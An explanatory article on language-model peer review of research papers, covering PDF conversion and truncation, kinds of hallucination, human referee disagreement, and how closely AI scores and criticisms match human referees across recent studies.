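# AI-Written Peer Reviews: Agreement with Human Referees, Hallucination and Context-Window Limits

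## What is a peer review, and how does a language model write one?

In peer review, experts called referees or reviewers judge a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. They read the manuscript, write a report on it and recommend acceptance or rejection. Since 2023, researchers have also tried using large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to review papers. These models can produce a report in minutes. An AI review is a referee report written entirely by a language model, and an AI reviewer is the system that writes it. The first conference-wide trial came in autumn 2025, when AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference, attached one AI review to each of 22,977 submissions. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that their system wrote all of the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper.

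### From submission to decision

A journal editor sends a manuscript to several referees, who usually work unpaid and anonymously. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues write in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that using several referees makes bias less likely, raises the chance of catching errors, and brings in the expertise that an interdisciplinary paper needs. Each referee advises the editor to accept the paper, ask for revisions or reject it. The authors answer the reports and usually revise the paper, and the editor decides. The process typically takes nine to eighteen months from submission to publication.

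Machine-learning conferences review thousands of papers at once on a fixed schedule and publish many of the reviews, which is why so much research on AI reviews relies on them. The two most important here are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). In its 2026 guide, ICLR tells referees to read the whole paper, look up related work, and determine what problem the paper tackles, whether the literature motivates the approach, whether the results support the claims, and what the work adds to knowledge. Referees then write a summary, list strong and weak points, recommend acceptance or rejection with reasons, and ask the authors questions.

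Referees record much of their judgement as scores. On the form in NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), a referee rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 (an educated guess) to 5. In 2021 the overall score at NeurIPS ran from 1 to 10, so a two-point gap means different things in different years. How the criteria apply also depends on the paper. NeurIPS (2026) kept the same four but told referees not to penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments.

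An area chair, a researcher in charge of a batch of papers, oversees the rest of the process. Under the NeurIPS 2026 schedule, referees had four weeks to write their reviews. Authors received the reviews on July 22 and had until July 27 to submit a reply, called a rebuttal. The authors, referees and area chair then had a week to discuss the paper together, and the referees and area chair had another week without the authors. Referees can change their scores at this stage. The area chair then writes a meta-review, which weighs the reviews, the rebuttal and the discussion and recommends a decision. More senior chairs compare decisions across the conference. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a pilot that added an early meta-review before the rebuttal to guide the authors' reply.

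An AI review supplies only the report at the start of this process. The AAAI system gave no scores and no recommendation, and people made every decision. Human referees can also write their own reviews with help from a language model, which ICLR allows and, from 2026, requires them to disclose.

### From PDF to AI review

An AI reviewer starts from the same PDF as a human referee. A PDF records how a page looks, but usually not which lines belong to one column or that a small raised 2 is an exponent, so software first has to work out the reading order and the formulas from the layout. Horn and Keuper (2025), in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, tested more than 20 converters on 100 artificial pages containing 2,052 formulas whose correct form they knew. Some converters left formulas out, ran several into one, or read straight across a two-column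 page. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) reports that commercial tools also merged lines from adjacent columns.

Horn and Keuper had a language model, acting as an LLM judge, score each formula from 0 to 10 for how well its meaning survived conversion. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with those of human raters. The best converters averaged above 9.6, while GROBID, a long-established tool for scientific papers, averaged 5.7. Even the best converters occasionally made severe errors, although the test pages were clean and synthetic, with no scans or tables. A single lost exponent can lead an AI reviewer to object to an equation that isn't in the paper.

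Page images offer an imperfect way around the conversion. Biswas and colleagues first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 only the PDF, which it takes in as extracted text and page images, and it misread mathematical notation and table structure in its reviews. So they also supplied a second copy from olmOCR, a model that transcribes pages and writes formulas in LaTeX code. People who answered the survey after the conference still complained about misread equations and tables.

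The program then joins the paper to its instructions. A simple AI reviewer uses a single prompt, but the AAAI system used a chain of them. A base instruction set the task and explained how to use the two copies together. Five rounds followed, on the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, and each included the prompts and answers from all the earlier ones. The model could run Python code in the rounds on evaluations and correctness, and could search the web for related published work in the round on significance. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version.

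A language model processes its input and output as tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A 9,000-word paper is about 12,000 tokens, and page images use tokens too. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including the instructions, the paper and the reply. At AAAI it was 400,000 tokens, yet the team still resampled every image to a standard resolution so that high-resolution figures would not overflow it.

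If a paper is longer than the model's input limit, the program may truncate it to fit, often by keeping the beginning and dropping the end. Unless the program marks the cut, nothing in the input shows that text is missing, and the review may complain that the paper lacks an experiment that appears on its last pages. The effect depends on where the cut falls. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages, and NeurIPS (2026) lets referees decide whether to read the supplementary material, so a model that loses only the appendix still has as much as a human referee must read. If the cut falls on page six, the model may lose the main results.

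A language model writes a review one token at a time. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that most current models predict each token from the ones before it. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the instructions, the paper and whatever it has already written; the program picks one, appends it and repeats. The paper shapes those probabilities, but so do patterns learned in training, which can produce sentences that fit almost any paper, such as "the authors should compare against stronger baselines". Nothing in this process checks a finished sentence against the manuscript. The self-critique round at AAAI adds such a check, but the same model performs it, also token by token.

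A hallucination is a fluent statement that nothing in the paper or the world supports. Reviews contain three kinds, and it pays to keep them apart because each needs a different check:

- A comment on unseen content discusses text or figures that the model never received. Finding one means comparing the review with the model's actual input. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, a test set for AI reviewers, gave their models text only and still got occasional remarks about figures from every one of them.
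- A false claim about the paper concerns material that the model did receive, and the manuscript contradicts it or does not support it. Here the review has to go side by side with the manuscript.
- An invented citation is a reference to a work that does not exist, which a search of the literature can settle.

Some errors are hard to classify. When truncation removes an experiment from the input and the model complains that it is missing, the complaint is false of the paper but true of the input, so it belongs with the comments on unseen content. An objection to a garbled formula is also a false claim about the paper, but the formula was garbled when the paper was converted to text, and a more capable model given the same text might well make the same objection.

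### How far human referees agree

The easiest way to grade an AI review would be to compare it with a human one, if human reviews agreed with each other. NeurIPS has tested twice whether they do. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of 1,678 submissions at random, split the referees into two groups, and had each group judge all 170 papers independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reanalyses the data. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how they duplicated a random tenth of submissions and formed two separate committees for each paper, without telling the committees that a second copy existed. The papers' authors knew, and responded to both sets of reviews.

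| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split expected if both decided by lot | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Correlation of the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 (final scores) |

If two committees each accept a share *p* of papers at random, they will disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. The real committees disagreed only somewhat less often than that, and about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the process were rerun. Agreement was weakest on the papers chosen for talks or spotlights. In 2021 one set of committees chose 29 and the other chose 25, with three in common.

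Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of the split papers why the two committees had reached different decisions. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The experiment may slightly overstate the noise, because some authors put more effort into defending the copy with the better scores.

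Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a score is opinion. They modelled the score that referee *j* gives paper *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

where *f* is the part of the judgement that all referees share, *b* is how generous or harsh the referee tends to be, and *ε* is that referee's own view of that paper. Fitted to about 6,000 scores, the variances came to 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. So once one corrects for harshness, half of the variation in scores is particular to the referee. By this model, two single referees should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence regard that as consistent with the 0.55 they observed between committees. But the 0.55 compares averages over at least three referees, which by the same arithmetic should correlate at about 0.75. If anything, then, the model understates how much the committees differed.

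Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by counting their references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Seven years after the 2014 reviews, they found no correlation between scores and citations among accepted papers, although rejected papers with higher scores did tend to have more citations. Journals are no more consistent. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an average kappa of about 0.17 between journal referees, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

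Deng and colleagues studied the written content of reviews as well as the scores. They collected 3,900 papers, 300 per conference per year, from ICLR (2017 to 2025) and NeurIPS (2021 to 2024). They used language models to split the reviews into single points and sort these into 23 kinds of issue, from experimental design to the legibility of figures. On average, one referee covered 5.10 of the 23 kinds, and all the referees of a paper together covered 9.23. In over 13% of papers, the highest and lowest overall scores differed by at least 4 points. This share describes the sample rather than an ordinary year, because Deng and colleagues picked papers evenly from four score bands, which overrepresents very good and very bad papers.

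They also looked for points that referees got wrong, using the meta-review to settle open conflicts. Conflicts between referees exposed at least one mistaken point in 22% of papers, and conflicts between referees and authors did so in 76%. I would not rely on the 76% figure, because PhD students who checked a sample agreed with only 67% of those verdicts, and with 50% for rejected papers.

If one referee covers about a fifth of the possible issues, a point that appears only in the AI review may be an error or something the human referees left out.

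"Matching human judgement" can therefore mean three things. First, an AI review may give the same scores as human referees. Researchers measure this by score alignment, which is one minus the average gap between two reviewers' scores on a 0-to-1 scale, or by rank correlation, which is how similarly two reviewers order papers. A system that gives every paper a middling score will have decent score alignment but cannot rank papers. Second, an AI review may raise the same points, which is usually measured by overlap, the share of one review's points that another review also makes. Third, readers may find an AI review as good as a human one, which does not require it to agree with the other referees.

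The fair comparison for a model's scores and points is how well one human referee agrees with the others on the same paper. Neither a human nor a model can achieve perfect agreement. Using Cortes and Lawrence's variances, even a system that knew the shared part of every score exactly would correlate with a single referee at only about 0.71, the square root of one half.

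## Do AI reviewers give papers the scores that human referees give?

The best models of the past year rank papers about as well as a single human referee does, but their scores match human scores less closely. Some models rate nearly every paper two or three points above the human average, a few are harsher than people, and several give every paper about the same score. How well a model agrees with human referees also depends on the measure used, because the four common measures can give opposite results for the same reviews.

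### Four measures of agreement

Score alignment is one minus the average gap between AI and human scores, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. A 1–10 scale spans nine points, so an average gap of 1.8 points gives an alignment of 0.8.

Rank correlation is 1 if two reviewers put the papers in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Adding two points to every score one reviewer gives does not change it. Some studies also report Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores instead of the ranks but does not change with a constant shift either.

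Krippendorff's alpha allows for agreement by luck. The formula is

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is how much the reviewers of the same paper disagree, and *D*ₑ is how much they would disagree if someone dealt the same scores out to the papers at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. In the ordinal version, the distance between two scores depends on how many of the ratings lie between them, so the step from 5 to 6 counts for more when many papers sit there. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, a benchmark of AI reviewers, chose this version because ratings are ordered categories, their distribution changes from year to year, and papers have different numbers of referees.

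AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares a model's scores with only the conference's accept-or-reject decisions. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5.

Suppose human referees give five papers average scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the conference accepts the top two. One model gives every paper a 5. Another gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

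| | Always 5 | Always two points too high |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 1.2 points | 2 points |
| Score alignment | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Rank correlation | none (all papers tie) | 1 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The model that always gives 5 has the best score alignment because 5 is in the middle of the human scores, but it does worse on everything else. If the conference accepted every paper with a 6 or more, using the generous model's scores would admit four of the five papers. The chairs could correct this by raising the threshold to 8, but no threshold would make the constant 5 useful, because every paper gets the same score.

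A program that gives every paper the conference's average score can beat a human referee on score alignment. Cortes and Lawrence give variances of 1.28 for shared judgement, 0.24 for a referee's harshness and 1.27 for the referee's own view. The gap between one referee and the average of three others then has a variance of (0.24 + 1.27) × (1 + 1/3), or 2.01. The gap between the program and the same three referees has a variance of 1.28 + (0.24 + 1.27)/3, or 1.78, so the program is closer than the referee without reading any papers. A model that exceeds the human baseline on alignment may have good judgement, or it may only have learned what scores referees usually give.

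### Scores and rankings on recent papers

In one study, a model's scores were closer to the human average than a held-out human referee's were. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, took 12 accepted and 12 rejected ICLR 2026 papers from each of 21 subject areas, 504 in all. They removed the authors' names, the figures and the appendices, and had six models review each paper and rate it from 1 to 10. For the human baseline, they held out one referee per paper and compared that referee's score with the average of the others. They compared each model's score with the same average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an alignment of 0.882, against 0.835 for the held-out referees. On a ten-point scale, this means the model's scores differed from the referees' average by a little over one point on average, and the held-out referees' scores by about a point and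 a half.

| Reviewer | Average score | Score alignment | Brier score | Spread over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 0.882 | 0.215 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 0.811 | 0.243 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 0.791 | 0.238 | 1.24 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | – | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | – | – | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | – | – | 0.49 |
| Human referee | – | 0.835 | – | – |

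Claude probably leads partly because its average score is close to the likely human average. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) collected another sample from the same conference, in which human scores averaged 5.18 for accepted papers and 3.65 for rejected ones. A sample that is half accepted and half rejected should therefore average about 4.4, and Claude's average was 4.68. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were each nearly a point off, one below and one above, and both had worse alignment than people.

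But Claude Sonnet 4.6 does more than give typical scores, since its AUROC was 0.71. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also turned each model's scores into probabilities of acceptance and computed the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.250. Claude's 0.215 is a modest improvement on that, while GPT-5.5's 0.243 is barely better. GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini on alignment but worse on the Brier score, so the two measures can give different rankings for real models, as they did in the worked example.

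*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) tests an automated reviewer that collects five reviews from OpenAI's o4-mini and has a model acting as area chair merge them. It scored 69% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer gets right. The human committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, each predicting the other's decisions, scored 66%. For a yes-or-no verdict, balanced accuracy equals AUROC, so the human figure can be compared with Claude's 0.71. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from NeurIPS and Claude's papers from ICLR, and because a yes-or-no verdict carries less detail than a score, which probably lowers the committees' figure. Still, it suggests that a good model predicts a conference's decisions roughly as well as a second human committee would.

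Like the generous model in the worked example, OpenAI's GPT-5 gives scores far from the referees' but ranks papers decently. Fichtl and colleagues randomly sampled 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, of which 29 were rejected, 20 were accepted as posters and one was accepted as a talk. They downloaded the PDFs after ICLR had published its decisions but before revised versions replaced the originals, so the models read the same versions as the referees. They gave each model the conference's reviewing guidelines, turned off web search, and had it fill in the review form one field at a time.

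| | Humans | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Rank correlation with the human average | – | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Pearson's correlation with the human average | – | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Accepted minus rejected, in points | 1.53 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

GPT-5's average score differs from the referees' by 2.5 points, so the average gap on individual papers must be at least that large. Its score alignment is therefore about 0.75 at best, well under the human baseline of 0.835. GPT-5 does much better on rank correlation, where its 0.60 is in the range of a single referee. Cortes and Lawrence's variances imply that one referee's scores should correlate at about 0.57 with the average of three others. With only 50 papers, though, GPT-5's true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75. The open-weight models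 Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL gave nearly every paper an 8, so their scores barely distinguish one paper from another.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, looked for finer distinctions by comparing 100 ICLR 2026 papers chosen for talks ("orals") with 100 posters and 100 rejected papers. They matched the papers by topic because a model could otherwise do well just by favouring fashionable subjects. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, with the same instructions and no web search. All three models' training data ended before the submission period.

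All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones. The median fell from 6 to 4 for GPT-5.4 and Claude, the same as for human referees, and from 8 to 6 for Gemini. None of them told orals from posters. Human medians rose from 5.33 for posters to 6.5 for orals, whereas each model had the same median for both groups. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored rejected papers and posters about as people did and were harsher on orals, while Gemini was more generous throughout. (The models also complained more often than people did about missing baselines.)

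Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez take the models' failure to separate orals from posters as a sign that broad agreement doesn't extend to finer judgements. This may be weak evidence, because area chairs used the human scores in this comparison to pick the orals, so those scores were bound to separate the two groups. Two independent committees at NeurIPS in 2021 barely agreed on which papers deserved a talk or spotlight. A fair test would compare how well a model and a second committee pick out orals. The design may also make the models look better than they are. The PDFs displayed the decision, which the researchers had to remove, so the models read later versions than the referees had, and revision may have improved the accepted papers most.

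GPT-5's scores agree with human referees' scores about as well as the referees' scores agree with each other. Żurawicki and colleagues had five models review 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, 100 per conference per year from 2021 to 2025. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.34 among the referees at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. Between GPT-5 and the human panels, it was 0.36 and 0.26. OpenReviewer, a small model trained on real reviews, came close at 0.32 and 0.22, while the far larger DeepSeek-V3 reached only 0.14 and 0.12. Neither the referees nor the models came close to 0.667, the minimum that statisticians usually require to call ratings reliable.

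GPT-5 may have seen some of those reviews in training, because ICLR and NeurIPS publish them. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) therefore excluded GPT-5 from their experiment on papers from 2025 in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*. But memory can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, before the ICLR 2026 referees had written their reviews, and it still ranked the 50 ICLR 2026 papers about as well as one referee would.

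### Leniency and flat scoring

Nearly all the open-weight models of 2025 gave papers higher scores than human referees did. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, first gave five such models only the title, keywords and abstract of 26,391 papers. The highest rank correlation with the referees' scores was 0.15, and the correlation for Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was about zero. They then gave nine models the full text, but agreement with the referees did not improve correspondingly. The models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, about three to five points above the referees' averages.

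The models were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that referees had rated 3 or lower, but by only 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers rated 7 or higher. Akella and colleagues conclude that the models do a reasonable job on strong papers. The figures don't support that, because a program that gave every paper an 8 would also be close on strong papers, by luck, and far off on weak ones.

To separate what a model does alone from what people do with its help, Sharma and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to review papers from the 2025 editions of ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference. They did not tell it to be harsh or lenient. They used one human review of each paper to judge its quality and left that review out of the comparison. Almost all of GPT-4o's ratings fell between 6 and 7 at every level of quality. At ICLR, it scored papers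 without detectable AI text 1.6 points above the referees, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the sample contained only accepted papers. So GPT-4o inflated scores mostly for papers that people had rated low.

Scores were much less flat in reviews by people who had used a model. Sharma and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper across 10,945 ICLR papers, counting a review as AI-assisted if a statistical test of word frequencies attributed more than 15% of its text to a model. Assisted reviews scored ordinary papers about a quarter of a point higher. The difference was 0.4 to 0.5 on papers with a quality rating of 3 or lower, and it disappeared on good papers. Assisted reviews matched the final decision 73.8% of the time, against 77.7% for unassisted reviews. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may lower the model's score, ask it for harsher criticism, or use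 it only to write up a judgement they have already made, but the data don't show which.

Newer models differ in how lenient they are. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports the scores that six AI reviewers gave the same 150 papers when each carried a statement that its authors had used no AI. The model Jev averaged 8.43, and Gemini's Flash and Pro models averaged 8.08 and 7.73. All three rated at least 96% of the papers "weak accept" or better. The Claude models Haiku and Sonnet scored the papers much lower, averaging 3.95 and 4.29, and gave at least a weak accept to 7% and 17% of them. For comparison, ICLR (2026) accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions, or 39% of those that stayed in until the decision. Instructions also matter. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the models not to give vague sections the benefit of the doubt. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 averaged 3.55, more than three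 points below what GPT-5 gave to papers from the same conference under a different prompt.

A model that scores papers too generously is easier to correct than one that gives good and bad papers similar scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 230 papers. When every score of 6 or more counted as an acceptance, the model's verdicts agreed with the real decisions at a kappa of 0.046, which is hardly better than chance. Moving the threshold until the model rejected the same share of papers as the real decisions did raised kappa to 0.288. Averaging up to five runs per paper with the threshold fixed at 6 left kappa between 0.046 and 0.052, because averaging reduces random noise but doesn't correct scores that are too high overall. Moving the threshold works only if good and bad papers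 get different scores. GPT-4o's scores differed very little between good and bad papers, and Llama 4 Scout's didn't differ at all.

### Repeatability

A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same model can give the same paper different scores. In October 2026, a team led by Zongrui Yang at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each, for nearly 14,000 reviews. According to a news report by Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent, giving 56.5% of the papers the same score in all ten runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

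Giving a paper the same score ten times in a row is a hard test, though Voss treats GPT-6 Sol's 56.5% as a failure of the most basic requirement of a reliable reviewer. If every paper's score were equally likely to change, the model would need to give its usual score about 94.5% of the time to reach 56.5%, since 0.945 to the tenth power is 0.57. More probably, some papers' scores never change and those of papers near the boundary between two scores change often. There is no human figure to compare, because conferences don't ask a referee to review the same paper ten times from scratch.

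Rerunning most of the models changes a paper's score much less than changing the referee would. Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran each of their six models ten times on ten papers. For GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL, the scores of one paper had a standard deviation of about half a point. From Cortes and Lawrence's variances, the standard deviation between different referees of one paper is √(0.24 + 1.27), or 1.23. The exception is Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose standard deviation of 1.24 makes a second run about as unpredictable as a second referee.

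Differences between runs matter most when they change the decision. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes reruns on up to 24 papers. A second run moved one paper across the acceptance threshold for Claude Opus 4.6, one for Opus 5.5, three for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and five for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two GPT models kept all 24 ratings. A new version of a model can also shift the scores. Opus 4.6 gave the papers a median percentile of 55, and Opus 5.5 gave them 45. A conference that set its threshold for one version would have to reset it for the next.

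Older and smaller models are much less consistent. GPT-4o-mini rated 11,513 papers three times from their abstracts alone, and the rankings from two runs correlated at only 0.363 on average. This inconsistency limits how closely the model can agree with human referees, and the average of all three runs correlated at 0.204 with the human ground truth.

A model's scores can also be consistent across runs because it gives most papers similar scores. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested models as judges of research by AI agents, which is a different task from refereeing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the stricter pass marks, GPT-6 Astra was consistent every time, but partly because it passed nothing.

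AI scores also vary with the instructions. Żurawicki and colleagues ran each model with a short generic prompt and again with the conference's own guidelines, then computed the alpha between the two sets of scores. GPT-5 got 0.76 on ICLR papers and 0.47 on NeurIPS papers. For the other four models the alpha was close to zero or negative, so their scores depended more on the prompt than on the paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were more stable in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' tests on 126 papers, where its average rose only from 4.3 to 4.7 as they cut the prompt down to the bare task. The paper's wording alone can also change AI scores. When the same researchers had a model rewrite each paper in confident and in cautious language, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

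### Shared judgement or typical scores?

The weaker models, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o, score papers within a narrow band, and their scores have little or no relation to which papers the referees preferred. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the three models that separated accepted from rejected papers do agree with the referees to some extent, because giving every paper a typical score could not have produced a rank correlation of 0.60 or an AUROC of 0.71. High score alignment, which usually gets the attention, is the least informative evidence of this agreement.

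Akella and colleagues found that the scores of their open-weight models tracked later citations better than they tracked the referees' scores. These weaker models may pick up a kind of merit that referees miss, in which case agreement with referees, who disagree so much themselves, could be the wrong target. But it is hard to rule out that the models simply recognised famous papers, since papers with years of citations were public long before the models finished training.

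*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on shared judgement. It covers 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Single models agreed with human referees' scores as well as other referees did, and Kimi K3 did best. This fits the results for GPT-5. Mueller then pooled up to eight models from different families, but eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human referees.

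The reason is that the models make the same mistakes. Averaging helps when one reviewer's error cancels another's. If each model is as accurate as one referee, and the errors of any two models correlate at *ρ*, then *n* models are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent referees. Eight models that are worth 2.4 to 3.0 referees imply a *ρ* of about 0.33 to 0.24. This is a simplification, since human referees' errors also correlate somewhat, and Mueller found the models' errors two to four times as correlated as theirs. By the same formula, even an unlimited supply of such models would be worth only three or four referees. The first AI score adds about as much as another person would, and each further one adds less.

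Other studies also found similarities among AI reviewers. *APRES* (2026) compared models' accept and reject decisions and found that models from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed least. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. A matching score from a second model is therefore weaker confirmation than one from a second human referee.

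Mueller also took the models through the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision. Their scores moved together throughout, and their shared errors persisted. Mueller tried six remedies, including choosing more varied models, pointing out weaknesses that the panel had missed and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

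## Do AI reviews raise the same points as human reviews?

The best current models raise about as many of a referee's points as a second referee would, but two referees of the same paper usually share only about a third of their criticisms or fewer. AI reviews also emphasize somewhat different issues from human reviews, and they repeat one another far more than human reviews do.

### Counting shared points

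To measure overlap, researchers split each review into single criticisms, usually with a language model. The model then matches criticisms in two reviews that make the same complaint about the same thing. The researchers divide the number of matches by a total, and the choice of total can reverse the result.

Suppose a paper's referees raise ten different points between them. Another referee raises four points, two of which match theirs. An AI review raises twelve, four of which match.

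| | Human referee | AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Points raised | 4 | 12 |
| Points that match one of the ten | 2 | 4 |
| Hit rate (matches ÷ the review's own points) | 50% | 33% |
| Coverage (matches ÷ the other referees' points) | 20% | 40% |
| Overlap coefficient (matches ÷ the shorter list) | 50% | 40% |

The AI review has twice the coverage but does worse on the other two measures. A review that listed every common complaint about machine-learning papers would have high coverage but a low hit rate.

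Real AI reviews are long enough for length to affect their overlap with human reviews. On the 50 ICLR 2026 papers that Fichtl and colleagues collected, GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words and the referees' averaged 454, partly because the model filled in the review form one field at a time. A typical GPT-5 review made 36 separate points, compared with 11 in a typical human review. GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses that the referees had collectively raised, while a held-out referee covered 27%.

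Fichtl and colleagues then limited each review to the average number of weaknesses a referee raised for that paper, and averaged its coverage over every possible selection of that size. With this limit, GPT-5 did about as well as a referee. The correction is rather severe, since a referee with room for eleven points wouldn't pick them at random. GPT-5's extra length wasn't all trivia either, since it covered 46% of the human criticisms that the matching model classed as essential, but only 12% of the minor ones.

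### GPT-4 and the referees of 2022 and 2023

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; published in *NEJM AI* in 2024) was the first large comparison. GPT-4 reviewed 3,096 papers from 15 Nature-family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions, although its input limit cut off the end of the longer ones. GPT-4 also matched criticisms between reviews by rating how similar they were, and Liang and colleagues kept only the pairs it rated strongly related or better. The matching had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and spurious matches) of 82% against human judgements of the same pairs.

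They reported hit rates. For a fair human baseline, they shortened the first referee's list to the number of points GPT-4 had made on the same paper.

| | Nature family | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's points that a given referee also made | 30.9% | 39.2% |
| A referee's points that another referee also made | 28.6% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4's points that at least one referee made | 57.6% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4's points that match a review of a different paper | 0.4% | 3.9% |

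The last row shows a test of whether GPT-4 was writing complaints that fit any paper. Liang and colleagues paired each AI review with human reviews of a different paper from the same journal and field, or from the same ICLR year, and the overlap almost disappeared. Most of the matches were therefore specific to the paper, though the ICLR figure is high enough that some could have been generic complaints.

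GPT-4 was more likely to raise a criticism when several referees had raised it. In the Nature data, it made 11% of the criticisms raised by only one referee, 21% of those raised by two, and 32% of those raised by three or more. Its overlap with referees was also highest on weak papers. For rejected ICLR submissions it was 47.1%, compared with 43.8% between two referees, and for papers chosen as talks it was 30.6%, compared with 23.5%. (The abstract gives 43.80% as GPT-4's figure for rejected papers, but in the results that number is the overlap between two referees.) Weak papers have flaws that nearly everyone sees, so a high overlap may be due as much to the paper as to the reviewer.

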